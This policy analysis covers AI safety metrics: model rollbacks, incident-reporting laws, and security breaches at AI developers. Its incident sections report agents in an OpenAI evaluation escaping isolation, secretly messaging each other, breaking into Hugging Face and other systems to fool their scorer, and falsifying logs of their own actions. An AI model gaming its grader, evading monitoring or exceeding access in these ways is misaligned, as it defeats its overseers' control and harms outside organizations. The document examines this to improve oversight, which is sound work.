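Every reversal for safety reasons is evidence that a fault got through release testing and that the developer was able and willing to act on it. A company with no reversals may have excellent tests, but it may also monitor its products badly or leave known faults in place. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers already have reputational, financial and legal reasons to avoid withdrawing a model. A regulator that penalized reversals would give them another.

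The nuclear industry has had this argument for decades, because a scram is also a protective action. Under an indicator program that preceded the ROP, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, warned the NRC that stressing scrams and forced outages could lead to unsafe practices among operators. In 2000, the same worry about manual scrams led the NRC to test a replacement for the ROP's scram indicator, but it later rejected the replacement. One commissioner doubted that the worry was justified, noting in a vote published by the NRC (2000) that the people who developed the indicators, including plant operators, hadn't expected them to meaningfully affect operators' decisions. The commissioner added that everyone agreed any scram, manual or automatic, indicates a challenge to the safety systems.

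Operators still report manual and automatic scrams together (NEI, 2026). This is reasonable for reactors because an operator who delays a manual scram may soon get an automatic one, which counts the same, so there is often little to gain by waiting. A regulator should be careful about copying this approach for AI, because nothing comparable forces a developer to withdraw a model.

A developer can also partly fix a fault without a visible reversal. If OpenAI had stopped after changing the system prompt on Sunday night, it might have reported no rollback, and hundreds of millions of people would have kept a model that it knew was badly trained. Penalizing developers for the number of reversals they report would make such partial fixes more attractive. Regulators would do better to follow the NRC, where crossing the first threshold for scrams leads only to an inspection. Reversing an AI release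 should lead to nothing worse than questions about what went wrong.

Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's report that the Fable order could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that enforcement without published criteria encourages gaming and selective compliance. Officials say a voluntary pause would have prevented the order, so a company could instead decide to pause a model sooner next time. Either way, it would be reacting to a single confrontation and would have no rule to plan around.

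### Better measures than the count

A regulator would learn more from a short record of each reversal than from the total. For the two cases here, much of that record is already public:

| | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First known warning | Expert testers, before the April 24 launch | Amazon's report, by June 11 |
| Time to reversal | About two days after OpenAI recognized the fault | About nine hours after the government's first call |
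| Possible exposure | Up to 500 million weekly ChatGPT users | Hundreds of millions of people had access, but the number who used the bypass is not public |
| Release tests | Some testers had doubts, but no test measured sycophancy | Testers found no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic expected narrow ones |

**Time to reversal** is the most promising of these for a response threshold, because a developer improves its figure by acting sooner. However, it is hard to decide when the clock should start. OpenAI took two days from recognizing the fault, but considerably longer from its testers' first doubts. If the clock started only at confirmation, a company could delay confirming a problem. Developers should therefore report the dates of the first written warning, the confirmation, the first partial fix and the full reversal. A regulator might then ask for an explanation whenever more than,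 say, three days passed between the confirmation and a fix.

A fast withdrawal isn't always good, though. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 within hours over what may have been a minor fault, which also cut off people who were using it to defend their own systems. The time allowed should depend on how serious the fault is. Anthropic's draft severity scale is meant to establish this for jailbreaks.

**Exposure** needs a different definition for each type of fault. Anyone who used the flattering GPT-4o could be affected by it, so the number of users is a sensible measure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users, an upper limit because not all of them would have used the update during the few days it was available. A jailbreak does harm only through the people who use it, so the measure should be the number of requests that got past the safeguards. Anthropic could at least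 look for such requests, because Fable 5 had been out for less than four days and the company kept its customers' data for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

**Whether anyone flagged the fault before release** may be the most useful fact to report, because it distinguishes a gap in the tests from a warning that managers overruled. OpenAI's case involved both. It is easy to give the testers too much credit in hindsight, though, because they may have had similar doubts about many updates that turned out fine.

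To find out whether testers' objections predict reversals, a developer would have to record their objections to every launch, including launches it never reverses. Suppose testers object to 10 of 50 launches, and the company later reverses 3 of those 10 but only 1 of the other 40. The reversal rate is then 30% for the launches they objected to and 2.5% for the rest, and managers should have listened. If the company instead reverses 1 of the 10 and 4 of the 40, the rate is 10% in both groups, and the objections don't predict reversals. Testers would also have to be able to object without being punished, since a company could otherwise improve its record by discouraging them from writing down their doubts.

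## Serious incident counts after the agent breaches of 2026

A count of withdrawn models leaves out models that were never released, and an unreleased model was behind the best-known AI incident of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without any human telling them to. California and the European Union already required developers to report serious incidents, so the breach tested whether those laws would produce a usable count.

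### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates their entry into Hugging Face's servers to July 11. The agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

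Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, KQED reports, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on the company's network on July 19. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

Earlier signs had appeared in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after the agents had caused an outage. The people leading the response didn't know the agents had built themselves a message board. They fixed the problems they knew about, and the tests resumed.

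OpenAI then let two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spend six days at its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

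The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, mostly the last week. It left out the agents' earlier behavior in training, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI handled the case. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. A regulator can therefore learn a lot about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

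### What the laws count, and how fast

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the three laws define it identically. It means any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
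- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The bar for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

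The EU's AI Act instead refers to "serious incidents". These include death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The deadlines also differ:

| Regime | Deadline for an ordinary report | Imminent danger to life |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours |
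| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay", which the voluntary Code of Practice turns into 2 to 15 days by severity | No separate rule in the states' form |

The clocks also start at different points. California's starts when a developer discovers the incident. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois clock also starts at reasonable belief, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Reasonable belief is a better trigger than discovery, because a company can take a long time to decide that it has discovered something.

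The states require little detail in incident reports. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. An official can count incidents with this information but would struggle to judge how close each one came to disaster.

### Why California didn't count the breach

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

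Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine its conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means they could find to finish a task. The exception for evaluations arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to include an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a material increase in catastrophic risk, because the harm was so limited.

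Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, and Snow testified 16 days before the full reports came out. The later evidence makes deception easier to argue. Wijk and colleagues found that agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts examined. However, the agents' stated aim was to trick the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no reasoning about hiding from humans. A lawyer could argue either way on whether this counts as subverting the developer's monitoring.

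A lawyer could also argue that the catastrophic-risk condition was met. The statute, in AGORA's copy, lists the kinds of conduct through which a model could cause a catastrophe, including unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the lawyer would still have to show that this made mass death or a billion dollars of damage materially more likely. Snow's reading of the law is defensible, and the problem is mostly the law itself. Officials would need a detailed investigation to know whether its conditions are met, but a report is supposed to alert them that there is something to investigate.

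California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found in late November that no breakout so far had clearly met the state's definition of such an incident. The official count for 2026 could therefore be zero, even though agents from several companies broke into other organizations' systems that year.

### The dispute in Europe

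OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that this breach was reportable and that future ones may not be.

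A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another event, the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. A count of formal reports would therefore leave out this incident and include only the one OpenAI formally reported, although the regulator knew about both.

The Act also may not cover these events, because it exempts research and the breaches happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers were disputing the Act's scope. Officials could still argue that a developer failed to properly assess the risks of its internal research.

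The AI Office had not yet opened an investigation that month, although several outlets reported that it had. A Commission spokesperson said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, and was assessing their replies. Anthropic received a request because its Claude model had attacked three organizations during tests. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such proceedings could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. As of December 6, there was no finding against either company.

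### One incident, twenty or none

In a simpler case, Anthropic's model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government site. This is one incident if counted by cause, or 20 if counted by submission. Under the state laws, it almost certainly counts as zero incidents, because nobody was hurt and nothing public suggests that the model was deceiving Anthropic.

The same rules give an even wider range of incident counts for the Hugging Face breach. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also entered a customer's environment at Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service.

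| Counting rule | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| One per underlying cause | 1 | 1 |
| One per outside party affected | At least 3 | 1 |
| One per agent in the attack, or per form submitted | About 700 | 20 |
| California's definition | 0, according to state officials | Almost certainly 0 |

Counting causes is the best of these methods for a regulator. Seven hundred agents working together are not really seven hundred separate failures, and a count of them would dominate the industry's total. But a count of causes alone would let a company report a large breach as a single incident without showing its size, so each entry should also give the number of outside parties affected and the number of unauthorized actions.

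The count should be reported with a measure of exposure too. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. The 1,200 on the message board would be 6% of 20,000 agents but only 1.5% of 80,000. OpenAI knows the exact number. For incidents during testing, a sensible measure would be the number of agent runs or the hours agents spent running, provided every developer counted them the same way.

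### Incidents that outsiders found

A developer can report only the incidents it notices or hears about, and outsiders were the first to reveal several of the 2026 cases. Hugging Face itself detected the intruders in its systems. Mission Local reports that agents hijacked a German website in May and that the incident became public only when Reuters linked it to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

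California lets members of the public report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the statute requires Cal OES to review developers' reports and only permits it to review the public's, and the annual summary covers only incidents it has reviewed. An incident that a developer missed could therefore stay out of the total even if someone else reported it.

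A regulator could estimate how much each company misses by having a second team search the same records. Suppose Company A finds 30 incidents in a quarter. An outside team searches independently and finds 10, of which 6 were already on A's list. A seems to catch about 60% of its incidents, so:

estimated total = incidents the company found ÷ share of the outsiders' finds already on its list = 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

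Company B finds 45 incidents, and its list already includes 9 of the 10 that the outside team found. Its estimated total is therefore 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50, the same as the other company's. B reports 50% more incidents because it searches more thoroughly, so a regulator with only the raw counts would wrongly choose to inspect B.

This method gives only a rough estimate. With only ten incidents found by outsiders, A's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Flagrant incidents are also more likely to appear on both lists, which makes a company's monitoring look better than it is. Both teams would also depend on the same logs, some of which the agents in the OpenAI case had falsified. The share of known incidents that outsiders found first would still be worth reporting next to the count, because if a company's count falls while that share rises, its monitoring has probably got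 worse.

### Reporting delay as a second indicator

Reporting time depends less than incident counts do on how hard a company looks for incidents. Fischer and Presta describe two long delays. After discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

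The one-month and two-month delays aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's figure is the time until it told the affected government, and Google's is the time until it told the public. Google may have warned the three companies much earlier. Telling the victim matters most at first, because the victim may still have an intruder in its systems or a vulnerability to fix. Developers should report separately how long they took to tell the affected party and the regulator.

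They also need a common starting point. These are the possible delays for the Hugging Face breach, all ending with OpenAI's disclosure on July 21:

| Starting point | Delay |
|---|---|
| A team at OpenAI sees agents with unauthorized internet access, late May | About 8 weeks |
| A security tool raises an alert, June 27 | 24 days |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, July 5 | 16 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's servers, July 11 | 10 days |
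| OpenAI connects the breach to its own agents, July 20 | 1 day |

OpenAI's reporting looks prompt if measured from July 20 and very slow if measured from May. The longer figures are partly unfair, since nobody could have reported a break-in at Hugging Face before it happened. But measuring from July 20 is too generous, because a company that investigates slowly would get the same score as one that identifies its agents within an hour. The fairest starting point is probably the first internal record of the behavior that led to the incident, with the date of confirmation reported next to it. That record should count no matter which team holds it, because the people who led OpenAI's response in July didn't know that one team had seen the agents' messages in May.

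Delay meets the three tests fairly well. A company can collect the dates routinely, and a regulator can compare delays once every company counts from the same starting point. The laws already contain time limits that could serve as thresholds. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied to the Medicare breach, the month-long delay would have been about ten times the limit. A regulator could respond to a late report by requesting the company's internal timeline, a modest step that would show where the delay occurred.

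A company can still improve its average reporting delay by never reporting its worst cases. Suppose it reports eight incidents within two days and has known about two others for 40 days without reporting them. Its average delay is two days or less because the average leaves out the two unreported incidents. The regulator should therefore ask how many known incidents are past the deadline and still unreported, and check the answer in audits. If an outsider later reveals an incident, the company should have to produce its earliest record of it.

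A short deadline also means first reports will contain mistakes. California and New York rightly let developers file amended reports. OpenAI came to a similar view after the Medicare breach, when it apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

### Near misses and events during training

In September 2026 GovAI recommended that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also called for independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, someone would check the fixes, and other companies would learn from the failures.

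The Hugging Face timeline is a good argument for including near misses. If a 72-hour rule had covered agents escaping their test environment, an alert on June 27 would have required a report by June 30, eleven days before the break-in. A report on the late-May observations would have come even earlier. These reports might have changed nothing, because OpenAI's own on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue, and a regulator would have needed someone competent enough to disagree and quick enough to act. But the company would have had to consider, in writing, whether it had contained its agents.

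OpenAI has since produced something close to a near-miss indicator. It reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and measured how often agents probed off-limits parts of the system and how often they sent each other unauthorized messages. Both rates rose over the run. A regulator would want this sort of leading indicator, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring tool with hindsight, and the version it had in May might not have shown the rise.

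Near misses like these are too common to report individually. The oil and chemical industries therefore sort events into tiers. Under the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, Tier 1 covers leaks with the most serious consequences and Tier 2 covers lesser leaks. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure relief device having to open, and Tier 4 covers weaknesses in day-to-day practice, such as overdue maintenance. Companies publish Tiers 1 and 2 and use Tiers 3 and 4 mainly to manage their own plants.

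An AI version could put deaths and major damage in the top tier and unauthorized entry into an outsider's systems in the second. Escapes that affected nobody outside the company would go in the third, and blocked attempts in the fourth. The Hugging Face and Medicare portal breaches and the Gemini hacks would be second-tier events. Developers would report these individually and give quarterly rates for the third and fourth tiers. A single second-tier event could trigger an independent investigation, while a sharp rise in a lower tier would lead only to questions.

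#### Burden and legal exposure

Companies can object that this reporting takes time away from fixing problems. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that even the existing quarterly summaries of internal risk could become a formality that doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the risks. More categories would mean more forms, which a small state office might not read.

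Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting the burden of reporting. A developer could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards, and leave less urgent events for a periodic report. This would suit the lower tiers well but would do less about the shortage of people to read the reports. That shortage is a good reason to collect rates for minor events and keep long narratives for a few serious ones.

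Legal exposure is the harder objection, because a company that describes its own failure in detail may be giving evidence to a prosecutor or the victim's lawyers. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 think tank proposal, recommends safe harbors to protect developers from liability for what they report. GovAI wants governments to pilot such arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. The EU currently offers much less protection. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but a company that files one can still face an investigation. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach and may soon face formal proceedings over it, which could make other developers less willing to report.

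A safe harbor could also protect a company that had been reckless, so its limits matter. American aviation offers a model. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive the penalty. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations get no protection.

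A similar rule for AI would protect companies that promptly report near misses, but leave them liable for harm to outsiders. It would have covered what OpenAI saw in May and June, but not the break-in. The protection should lapse if a company misses the reporting deadline, so that it has more to lose by waiting than by reporting. Confidentiality would also help, though it has drawbacks for the public.

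### The unfinished federal process

The US federal government has so far relied on requests and voluntary commitments. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The incident practices that federal agencies published in October are also voluntary. The Super Intelligence Force wants immediate disclosures, but the process for them was still being designed. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that no federal law clearly required companies to report a breakout.

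The design of the federal regime matters even though it is voluntary, because California and New York can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. Illinois can do so only if the federal regime also requires independent outside audits. A single federal definition could therefore determine what developers count in California and New York, and in Illinois too if the regime required those audits. If the task force borrows the states' definition, another breach like the one at Hugging Face could still go uncounted. If its definition instead covers unauthorized access to outside systems, including during tests, and specifies when the reporting period begins, developers would have a common count and a common measure of reporting delay for the first time.

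## Security incidents at AI developers

In the breaches of July 2026, a developer's models broke into other organizations. Outsiders also break into developers' systems, and employees and contractors misuse the access they have. The worst outcome would be the theft of a leading model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief with a copy could run the model without safeguards, and the developer could never get the copy back.

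Under the state laws, the theft of a model qualifies as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and study it for a year before any of the three laws clearly required a report.

### Three breaches and how long they lasted

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic gained access anyway by exploiting a flaw in a data platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's August risk report, this route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside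 tip, cut off access within 90 minutes and closed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data.

Bloomberg had reported a similar incident in April. According to Fortune (2026), a group that included an Anthropic contractor guessed where the company hosted the model, using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. This is probably the same event, since both accounts involve a vendor and the dates fit. If so, the accounts differ on when it ended. The group reportedly still had access after Anthropic had told Bloomberg it was investigating, which is hard to reconcile with the 90 minutes given in the other account unless Bloomberg's information was out of date.

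OpenAI's breach the following month came through a supplier of free software. According to Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, an attacker had published 84 malicious versions of components from TanStack, a widely used programming library. Malware in those versions reached two employees' computers and stole a small number of credentials from OpenAI's internal code. That code also contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced them.

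OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on May 13 in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), but did not say when it had detected it. Grafana Labs, another victim, dates the attack on its own systems to May 11, so OpenAI probably disclosed the attack within about two days of detecting it. OpenAI informed the platform companies that check its apps and hired an outside forensics firm. It found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials.

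Theft by insiders can go unnoticed for much longer. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. According to the Justice Department's indictment, Ding began copying files to a personal account in May 2022. Google began looking into his uploads in December 2023, about 19 months later.

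### Figures to request each quarter

A regulator could ask every developer for five figures:

| Figure | Type | How a company could improve it without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed unauthorized access, by severity | Lagging | Look less hard for intruders |
| Time to detect and time to contain | Lagging | Leave out cases with no clear start date |
| Critical software fixes past their deadline | Leading | Rate fewer flaws as critical |
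| People and automated accounts with access to weights | Leading | Let several people share an account |
| Results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in | Leading | Give the testers an easy target to defend |

Severity should depend on what an intruder could access, because it is often impossible to establish what they viewed. Access to model weights would rank highest, followed by use of a restricted model, then access to internal code and credentials. The Mythos case would rank above the TanStack case, even though the contractors apparently did little harm.

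The regulator needs detection and containment times separately. Anthropic's containment time of 90 minutes is excellent, but by then the contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic hadn't known for more than 99% of that time. Containment also needs a defined end. OpenAI isolated the two computers immediately, but planned to wait until June 12 to fully revoke the old Mac certificate so that users had time to update. Its containment time could be counted as hours or as a month.

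Overdue fixes are a leading indicator because attackers often use flaws that a company already knows about. OpenAI's case suggests a related indicator, the share of computers that have a required protection. After an earlier attack of the same kind, the company had begun installing settings that would have blocked the TanStack download, but the two affected computers didn't have them yet. A report on the rollout would have shown that some computers were still unprotected before anyone exploited this, although it couldn't have shown which ones the attacker would hit.

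A count of people with access to model weights depends heavily on how access is defined. Suppose 200 engineers have permanent access. Over a 90-day quarter, that is 200 × 24 × 90 = 432,000 account-hours. If the same engineers instead have to request access in four-hour windows, and each does so five times, the total is 4,000 account-hours. Exposure has fallen by more than 99%, even though the same number of people have access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists a reduction in the human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the cut was large.

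### Why a count of zero is weak evidence

The most skilled intruders are the ones a company is least likely to notice. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a state's hackers get into a developer's systems, and the developer would detect 20% of such intrusions. After a year with no detected intrusion, the chance that one happened anyway is:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

The clean record has lowered the estimate only from 10% to 8%. For clumsy criminals, whom the developer would catch 90% of the time, the same record would lower it from 10% to about 1%. A count of zero incidents is therefore decent evidence about clumsy criminals, but they are the attackers who matter least.

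Penetration tests can help a regulator judge whether a developer that reports no incidents is failing to detect them, because the testers know how often they got in. If they get in ten times and the developer's staff notice six, the developer detects roughly 60% of intrusions. It would probably detect a smaller share of intrusions by intelligence services, which have more time and money than hired testers.

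A developer's count of incidents can be zero because nobody is recording them. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off Anthropic's filters against biological weapons on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting also turned off the log of suspicious conversations, so a count of flagged conversations on those platforms would have been zero.

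The Next Web reports that Anthropic later had another model reread the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, but nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from planned attack tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap was probably harmless. Still, Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. Searching old records can also miss incidents. When Anthropic first searched its test transcripts, it missed one of its models' break-ins at outside organizations (Anthropic, 2026).

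Even if every theft of model weights were detected, yearly counts wouldn't show a useful trend. A developer with a 2% yearly risk of a theft has a 94% chance of going three years without one. If the risk doubles to 4%, the chance is still 88%, so the regulator would probably see no thefts in either case.

### RAND's security levels

The alternative is to grade a developer by the attackers it could probably stop. Nevo and colleagues (2024) set out such a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for RAND, an American research organization. They identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defined five security levels, each with its own set of protections:

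| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
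| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A regulator can compare a developer's security level with how dangerous its model is. A developer at SL2 whose model would be worth millions to a criminal group has inadequate security, even if nobody has broken in. Security levels are therefore like SaferAI's control indicators, and SaferAI's Cybench example includes one, "security level 3".

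Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale, recommending higher levels as a model becomes better at automating AI research. Anthropic adopted its own standard, ASL-3, in May 2025 to protect weights from non-state attackers, and it is not the same as RAND's SL3. ASL-3 does not cover protection against "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic's 2025 policy defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. A regulator's "access to weights" figure would count these insiders, so it is most useful where the security standard is weakest.

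A security researcher's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds that ASL-3 still doesn't cover attacks by states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic believes that no frontier developer can stop such attackers, which probably puts the whole industry below SL4. By April, however, Anthropic had decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. A regulator could see the gap between the attackers Anthropic expects and those it believes it can stop, even if no theft has occurred.

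Levels are of limited use as quarterly indicators because a company might stay at the same one for years. They also depend on expert judgment about what would "probably" stop an attacker, so two honest assessors could disagree about a company near a boundary. A company that grades itself also has an incentive to choose the higher level.

### Checking the protections themselves

The specific protections behind a security level are easier to track and check than the level itself. Anthropic's August report lists ten protections for its model weights, including two-person approval for access, physical security keys, and a cap on how much data can leave its systems. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten and doesn't identify which six. A regulator would need the unredacted list, because a rule with many exceptions may protect very little.

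A cap on the data leaving a computing cluster can also help a regulator decide how quickly developers must detect a theft. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the cluster can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights would take 200 days. A developer that noticed within two weeks would lose at most 7% of the file, which is probably not enough to run the model. The regulator could use this calculation to set a maximum detection time well under 200 days, without needing a history of thefts. Real limits would be tighter, since a cluster that serves customers has to send out a lot of data and a thief can compress the file.

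*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' security as part of wider audits. It describes four levels of assurance and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Early audits would therefore still rely partly on what developers choose to show.

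Auditors can also overlook what the developer overlooked. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic concedes that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Penetration testers who can choose their own targets can help catch such gaps because they aren't limited to the systems the company lists for review.

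### What companies already have to report

Developers wouldn't have to start from nothing, since several existing duties already make them record dates and assess severity:

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US securities rules, adopted in 2023 | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material |
| EU data protection law | A breach of personal data that puts people at risk | 72 hours after the company becomes aware |
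| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of weights | Five days after the company becomes aware |

The securities rules cover listed companies such as Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has filed to list its shares, and the rules would also apply to it once it does. The rules cover systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so they can apply to a breach at a supplier. Each year, listed companies must also describe how they manage cybersecurity risk.

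Materiality is a poor basis for comparing developers. A $50 million breach could matter a great deal to a young company's investors and hardly at all to Alphabet's, so Alphabet might file nothing after the same event. The Mythos access might not have been material either, because the contractors took no weights or customer data. A safety regulator would care about the incident mainly because unauthorized people could use a restricted model with its biological filters off.

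New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the state's AI office, has had a cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers since 2017. Those companies must conduct annual penetration tests, review who has access to sensitive systems, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Each year, their top executive and security chief must certify compliance or acknowledge where the company falls short. The AI office could ask developers for much the same evidence, adding model weights to the list of sensitive systems and requiring the figures every quarter. It would still have to establish whether the RAISE Act's rulemaking power covers such requirements.

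## Reports on AI used inside the developer

Large frontier developers must send California "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" resulting from using their own models internally, according to the statute quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The summaries are due every quarter unless the developer gives the state written notice of another reasonable schedule. Of the duties in force in American AI law, this one is the closest to the regular reports that nuclear reactor operators file.

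Only the schedule is similar, since the law doesn't specify any figures. It is also unclear who in each company is responsible for the summaries. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) searched developers' published documents and the law for the person or team responsible and found nobody named, though they note that companies may have such a person and not say so. A regulator with questions about a figure would need to know whom to contact.

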